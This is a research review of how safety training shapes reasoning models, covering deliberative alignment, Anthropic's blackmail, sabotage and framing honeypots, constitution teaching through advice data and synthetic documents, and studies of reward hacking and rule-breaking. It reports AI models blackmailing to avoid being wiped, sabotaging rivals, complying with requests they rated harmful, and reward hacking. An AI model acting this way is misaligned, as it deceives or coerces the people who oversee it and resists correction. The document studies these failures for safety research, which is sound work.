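These models can detect harm and still fail to refuse, as Yin and colleagues' probe results suggested. When In and colleagues asked R1 models and ordinary chat models to identify harmful requests, both were nearly perfect, but the R1 models complied with far more of them. One small reasoning model, prompted to consider harm first, described writing a sexist email as unethical and then wrote it.

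Wang, Qin and colleagues saw the same failure in a version of their model that rated the safety of its own reasoning from 0 to 1. The model scored its plan for a violent protest 0.0, described the text as extremely harmful, and then gave the user such a plan. The researchers added a final step to the training traces in which the model looks up its lowest score and bases its answer on it. This reduced the attack success rate on jailbreak templates from 11.0% to 4.5%. The added step contains no new facts about harm or policy, so the gain probably came from tying the answer more closely to the judgement.

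Bad examples can weaken that connection. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that in some of R1's default traces, the model rejected the harmful request but hesitated over a harmless-looking part of it, such as an instruction to play a character. A safety filter removed worse traces but kept these, so their share of the data rose from 33% to 66%. When the researchers removed every other kind of faulty trace, R1-7B's attack success rate didn't improve. Removing the hesitant traces as well cut it from 45.0% to 21.0%, with 250 training examples in each case.

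A model can also learn from reasoning that evaluates answers instead of producing them. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* trained models only to check whether their own answers were safe, using expert reasoning as examples. The models' responses to users also became safer, including under unfamiliar jailbreaks. So the reasoning in the training data doesn't have to rehearse what the model should do when a request arrives, although we'd expect it to if the training mainly taught a recall habit.

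### Reasoning in the right style

Learning to imitate good reasoning traces does not reliably prevent unsafe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, fine-tuned six chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on policy-based traces from reasoning models. They used STAR-1's original 41,000 requests and removed the policies before training. The students learned to reason like their teachers but still gave unsafe answers, even after RL. These failures were often unstable, and when the researchers sampled eight answers to each request, many requests that had produced an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time.

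To find out where the unsafe answers came from, they compared each student with the same model before training. At every token of the request and response, both models assign probabilities to the possible next tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and the researchers averaged it over all L tokens:

Average divergence = (1/L) × Σ KL(student's probabilities ‖ original model's probabilities)

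For example, suppose only two next words are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If training raised the chance of the refusal word from 20% to 80%, the divergence at that point is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83. If training changed nothing, the divergence is 0.

In the student whose results Pathmanathan and Huang plot, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, unsafe responses had a lower average divergence than safe ones. The two groups were separated more clearly by the cosine similarity between the student's and the original model's hidden states at the last token, which is highest when the two point in the same direction. Unsafe responses had the higher similarity. They infer that these responses are left over from the original model, in places where training didn't change its behavior enough.

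The researchers also used this pattern across all the combinations of teacher and student. They generated eight responses to each request and picked the one whose hidden state was least like the original model's. This lowered the ASR by a relative 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark, whereas picking at random made almost no difference. After RL, the reduction was 22% to 48%. The selection also lowered scores on maths and general knowledge by 5% to 11%. It hardly helped with models that had been through ordinary instruction tuning, so the problem may be specific to training that adds reasoning.

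Pathmanathan and Huang report that the unsafe responses still tended to contain reasoning. The students therefore seem to have learned the style of the traces more reliably than the decisions that went with them, so an auditor who sees a familiar-looking safety trace can't assume that a safe answer will follow.

The measures don't prove that the original model's habits caused the failures, though. The original model would rarely write a refusal that discusses policy, so the two models will disagree about much of that text. Instructions for a harmful task look more like ordinary helpful text, which both models predict similarly. Unsafe responses could therefore score as closer to the original model simply because of their content. Calculating the divergence only on the part of the trace before any verdict would reduce this problem. Checking whether those traces contain the right rule would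 be more informative, since a student that states the rule and then breaks it has a different fault from one that never recalls it.

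## What happens when principles are taught without a recall step

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used training examples without reasoning traces to stop its models from blackmailing people in tests. These examples never had traces, whereas the ablations on open-weight models removed traces from examples that did. The safety gain was large, and it is the strongest evidence for the direct effect because the training did not require the models to recall a policy before acting.

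### The blackmail tests

In one test, the model is an AI agent with access to a company's email and an instruction to serve American interests. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, with the CEO and CTO's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair or let the wipe go ahead. Two similar tests give it the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call these tests honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave.

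Honeypots, unlike refusal benchmarks, contain no harmful requests. The model has to recognize on its own that one of its options is wrong, so it has fewer cues to recall a particular rule.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests. Kutasov and colleagues mainly attribute this to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They argue that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved considerably more in the sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't change the facts or ethics of the case, so some of the model's good behavior seems to have been tied to the character it had learned to play.

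### Explaining the choice as well as making it

Anthropic first trained the model on scenarios like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the opportunity to misbehave. SFT on these transcripts, about 30 million tokens, reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then generated the responses with a paragraph of principles in the system prompt and deleted the paragraph before training, which is context distillation again. The best paragraph described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, opposes deception, and argues openly against rules it considers unjust but leaves the final decision to humans. The responses now discussed the model's ethics and values more, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. The comparison gave similar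 results when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

The model avoids misbehaving in both datasets, so examples of the right action account for 7 points of improvement and the change in the responses accounts for another 12. But at least one published response generated without the added paragraph already included an explanation. In it, a model that inspects fishing boats describes its dilemma at length and concludes that sabotaging a rival system would compromise its integrity. The paragraph may also have changed the tone of the responses or the steps the model took instead of misbehaving. Training on the better responses with their explanations deleted would have isolated the effect of the explanations.

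In these experiments, "reasoning" means the explanation in the visible response, which the model learned to imitate. Anthropic turned off extended thinking, its name for the reasoning trace, in all of these training sets. Unlike OpenAI's models in deliberative alignment, the model therefore never practised consulting a policy in a trace.

But a visible explanation can guide the model's action, as a hidden trace can, if the model writes it before acting. In a published transcript generated with the added paragraph, the model lists its ethical obligations and then decides what to do. A model trained on such transcripts might learn to write about its obligations first and act on what it has written. The gain would then still depend on text the model writes before acting, but that text would be visible.

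### Advice for other people's dilemmas

Anthropic's most efficient dataset makes that account harder to defend. In this dataset, which Kutasov and colleagues call the difficult advice dataset, the user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. The user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude doesn't act, use tools or face a threat to itself.

In an example that the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid complains that staff must approve any automated defence that might affect more than 10% of the network, and that attackers are exploiting the delay. The architect asks whether the limit should be 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number because the decision belongs to the people who run the grid and perhaps to regulators. It asks what went wrong in 2019, when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests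 ways to speed up approval without removing it. Claude never mentions a constitution or cites a rule in its answer.

Three million tokens of this advice lowered the misalignment rate as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios did. The table gives the average rate on the three honeypots for versions of Claude Sonnet 4.

| Additional training | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| **None** | 22% |
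| **Test-like scenarios, 30 million tokens** | 15% |
| **Test-like scenarios with more explanation of values, 29 million tokens** | about 3% |
| **Test-like scenarios with more explanation of values, 85 million tokens** | about 1% |
| **Advice to users, 3 million tokens** | about 1% |
| **Advice, without improving the users' messages** | 2% |
| **Advice, without rewriting the responses** | 19% |

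The model trained on advice couldn't have learned its behavior in the tests by copying an action, since its training examples contained none like it. It also did better in a broader automated audit than the models trained on test-like scenarios. Training on such scenarios can fail to carry over to different situations. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

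The last row of the table shows how much the specification contributed. To build the dataset, Claude wrote scenarios based on principles from the constitution, improved the users' messages, and drafted responses under a system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude then read each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that section better. Without this rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, so 18 of the 21 points of improvement were lost.

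The text of a policy can therefore greatly affect the result even if the trained model never cites it. Here the constitution guided the tool that wrote the training examples, and training on those examples changed the model's weights. We can't credit all 18 points to the constitution, however, because rewriting the examples without it might also have improved them, and nobody tested that.

### Teaching the constitution through documents

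*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends Claude to have. The advice data conveyed the constitution only through good examples, but Anthropic also tried teaching its content through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). In SDF, Claude generates blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and stories that would exist in a world where the constitution was widely discussed. A base model, which has had pretraining but no training as an assistant, then trains on these documents as it would on any other text. A short round of SFT on general chats follows so that the model can hold a conversation.

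A large set of these documents, emphasizing stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures come from the blackmail test alone and from models with little other safety training, so they aren't comparable with the 22% and 19% in the table above. The blackmail rate fell as the document set grew and was still falling at 350 million tokens.

One set of about 12,000 stories showed AIs with good "mental health", such as setting boundaries, managing self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, and narrated the characters' thoughts. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary conversations with users. A model could hardly recall a rule against blackmail from them, so this part of the gain looks much more like a change in character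 than recall. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure that the psychological theme matters, and suspect that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

#### Effects that survive reinforcement learning

To test whether the disposition would survive RL, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general SFT. The other three had SDF on the constitution, followed by general SFT, SFT on harmlessness, or SFT on questions about the model's values. All four then went through RL on tasks that reward harmless behavior. The models with SDF and good SFT data started ahead on the constitution tests and a short version of the automated audit, and they stayed ahead.

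RL can also improve behavior in the honeypots without any new principles. Anthropic took RL tasks in which a user makes a harmful request and, without changing the request, added longer system prompts and descriptions of tools the model had no reason to use. The misalignment rate on the honeypots then fell somewhat faster during training. The more varied settings seem to have helped the model apply what it had already learned in situations where it previously hadn't.

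### Recall of the constitution and behavior

Kutasov and colleagues also tested what the models knew about the constitution. They trained some models on documents and others on the same content rewritten as chats, in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers. The models trained on documents recalled more facts and made up fewer. On open-ended questions, which test behavior more than knowledge, the two groups' results were much closer. One possible reason for the difference in recall is that pretraining has already taught models to absorb facts from documents, whereas a chat may teach a model that the assistant tends to invent things when someone asks about its values.

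Among models trained on different mixtures of documents, those with better factual recall also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the constitution rather than just memorising it.

Both explanations predict this correlation between recall and good behavior. If a model behaves well because it recalls the constitution, better recall should lead to better behavior. But training on more documents could also improve recall and separately strengthen a disposition to behave well. Suppose recall and good behavior each have a correlation of 0.9 with the number of documents. They would then have a correlation of about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other, even if neither affected the other. Because the models trained on different numbers of document tokens, a fairer test would compare models with the same number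 of tokens but different recall scores.

Other results suggest that a model's behavior doesn't always match what it can recall. RL improved the models' factual recall without improving their scores on the open-ended questions, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, the model from which a user extracted much of the constitution's text. A model can evidently know what a document says about Claude without fully treating it as a description of itself.

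### The reasoning that Anthropic left in place

A model trained without reasoning traces can still reason when it is tested. Kutasov and colleagues publish examples of what models wrote in the blackmail scenario before and after training on advice. Before training, a model calls blackmail "an ethical gray area" and goes ahead because it could no longer serve its goal if it were removed. After training, a model considers five options. It rejects blackmail as manipulative, decides against spreading gossip about Kyle, considers raising concerns with management, and chooses to comply because the company's leaders have approved the wipe.

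The second passage says that a trustworthy AI must "accept legitimate oversight decisions even when they conflict with my preferences", which is close to what the constitution asks of Claude, though the passage doesn't name the constitution. The advice data may therefore have taught the model explicit recall without containing a recall step. Or the model may have acquired a disposition against blackmail, and the five options may only be how a model with that disposition writes.

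No experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* removed this reasoning. The simplest test would have the original model and the advice-trained model choose an action without reasoning first, and check whether the advice-trained model's misalignment rate was still about 21 points lower. If it wasn't, the researchers could restore the reasoning and delete only the sentences about oversight and values. Deleting sentences about survival made little difference in Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenarios, but those sentences gave a reason for blackmail, and reasons against it may matter more.

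Anthropic has shown that a model can improve greatly without training on policy citations or hidden traces. This supports a direct effect but doesn't establish one, because it is still unknown how the trained model reaches its decision in the test.

### Attempts outside Anthropic

The closest replication is Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which used Gemini 3 Flash and a short list of desirable traits. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote responses to users with difficult problems. Its prompt included the relevant trait and an instruction not to refer to the document explicitly. The researchers removed the prompt before training, so the model had no citations to copy.

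This advice-style data improved behavior on all four safety tests, one of them based on the same agentic misalignment research as Anthropic's test. In another, a simulated patient tried to get the model, acting as a therapist, to endorse delusions. Training on documents before the chats helped on most tests but not all. Google DeepMind spent weeks without getting a benefit from documents, and the training often damaged the model's abilities. That damage can be mistaken for safety, because a model that can no longer use a tool may appear to be refusing to misuse it.

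The researchers measured recall by asking abstract questions, such as what three important values are, and scoring how well the answers matched the list of traits. Training on documents improved recall much more than training on chats did. But the early models trained on documents could describe the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation, and it was training on chats that made the behavior robust. If recalling the traits had been enough, those early models should have behaved better too.

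Google DeepMind also describes a model that learned a disposition instead of a rule. The researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and every training example was reasonable by itself. But because nearly every example contained an unclear request, the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" A developer who saw only the training data might think the model had learned to ask only when a request was unclear.

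#### A mostly negative result from OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much weaker effects. The researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs choose the good option. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AIs choose the bad option, and a third copy on neither set. They then used SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and similar tasks to teach all three to reason, with no safety training.

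On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic chats and in tasks where the model acted as an agent. On blackmail, the model that had read about good AIs still behaved better than the one that had read about bad AIs, but both behaved better than the model that had read neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. It also says that such documents might make models better at noticing when they are being tested. Either effect could explain some of Anthropic's gain from stories, because Anthropic had no comparison with stories about badly behaved AIs.

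Differences between the two companies' experiments could explain their different results. OpenAI's documents described choices in particular scenarios and didn't teach a constitution. Its RL rewarded correct answers to technical problems, while Anthropic's rewarded harmless behavior, which could have reinforced what the documents had taught.

#### Choices without any written reasoning

One academic experiment measured a model's choices without leaving room for recall in a reasoning trace. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. Each reflection commented on the preceding text in light of a constitution and cited articles that might be relevant. They then used responses in the same style for SFT.

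The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report them or hide them so that patients can still get the drug. The researchers counted the option that a model assigned the higher probability as its choice, rather than having it write an answer.

In a model with 3 billion parameters, the reflections reduced the rate of risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining, and the model made better choices even when it had no opportunity to cite a principle. The training also taught the model to cite the constitution. When the researchers removed every SFT example that cited a particular article, the model still cited that article at 21% of the usual rate on average, while a model with ordinary pretraining never did.

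This is good evidence that a direct effect exists, but not that it accounts for most of the gain in bigger models, which can make more use of a trace. A model's preference between two printed options also may not predict what it would do as an agent. Timing mattered too, since adding the reflections only at the end of pretraining didn't improve choices in the dilemmas. That is in some tension with Anthropic's success in training on documents after pretraining, but Minder and colleagues used far smaller models and a different kind of text, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

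### Models that know the rules and don't follow them

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a test that let them control exactly what a model knew and what it had practised. The model works as a dispatcher in an invented world, assigning crews to trading voyages. It can follow a seven-clause Charter, which never mentions price, or choose the cheapest crew. For example, the Charter requires a crew to be skilled enough for the voyage and gives priority to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year.

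Researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter and the price pointed to the same crew. When the two later pointed to different crews, the model chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a model trained on unrelated documents. The fine-tuning examples gave only the assignment, with no reasoning, so the documents had changed how the model generalised from them.

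The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher violates the Charter by picking the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the Charter only 13% of the time, 77 percentage points less than the earlier model. Yet it did about as well on a quiz about the clauses and recited them about as readily, and its stated preference was still for following rules over maximising profit.

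This result weakens the case for inferring good behavior from a recall score. It doesn't support a robust disposition either, because about 160 examples overrode the tendency that 190 million tokens had created. The change might be less alarming than it sounds, since only those examples showed what to do when the Charter and the price conflicted.

#### Quoting the Charter and choosing the cheapest crew

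In another experiment, Baines and colleagues let a Gemma model reason before assigning crews and trained it with RL on the ambiguous assignments. In its reasoning, the model often used ideas from the Charter to narrow the options, and it sometimes quoted phrases that appeared only in the documents, but it then often chose the cheapest crew.

Here a model explicitly recalls a policy that isn't in its prompt, but the recall doesn't determine its answer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the clauses or was ignoring them. If it had forgotten the clause that decided the case, better recall might still have helped. The RL also rewarded the profitable and compliant choices equally, so the reward didn't favor acting on the Charter. OpenAI's graders, by contrast, reward answers that comply with the policy.

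Reminders gave a similar result. Telling a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to follow the Charter, without listing its rules, hardly changed the model's behavior. The model followed the rules more often when the prompt included all of them.

#### Rules without worked examples

Specifications cover more situations than any training set, so it matters whether a model follows rules that appear in its documents but not in its fine-tuning examples. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on examples that required only five of the Charter's seven clauses. The models learned those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance rate from 19% to 53% and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. A model that recalled and applied the whole Charter each time should have done far better.

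Much of the benefit came from worked examples inside the documents. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model followed the Charter in 65% of conflicts when the documents had the usual mixture of examples and description, and in 37% when they only described the rules, compared with 22% for the control. This fits Liu and colleagues' results with business policies. Anthropic's stories and sample conversations may also have worked partly as demonstrations, even though they looked like ordinary documents.

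The researchers copied public methods and caution that frontier developers probably have better ones. Most of the study's results also come from a single training run. Results were also discouraging in a second setting, which used an invented version of Python. Fine-tuning the models on four of its rules made them less likely to follow four others they had read about.

### How widely the training carries over

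What a model says about a principle can also be a poor guide to how later training will change the model. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used documents to teach models that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score, is acceptable. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to exploit flawed tasks without becoming harmful in other ways. The models did speak more favourably of reward hacking, but they still became broadly misaligned after RL taught them to do it. Telling the models during RL that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent this misalignment. Jose and Stastny found that documents could steer a model predictably when they created a new association, but not when they had to override an existing one. Most principles in a real constitution concern matters like honesty and harm, about which a model already has many associations from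 pretraining.

Anthropic's researchers also differ in emphasis on how broadly this kind of training generalizes. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This fits the results for the models Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios, which improved on the honeypots but not on the wider audits. Training can produce a real disposition that appears only in situations resembling the training data. The advice data is the main exception, but the evidence for it is limited to three honeypots and an automated audit.

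Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes the missing experiment harder to interpret in newer models. If a model still refused to blackmail Kyle after researchers took away its written reasoning, it might have a general disposition against blackmail, or it might have worked through the same principles without writing them down. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity to tell which.
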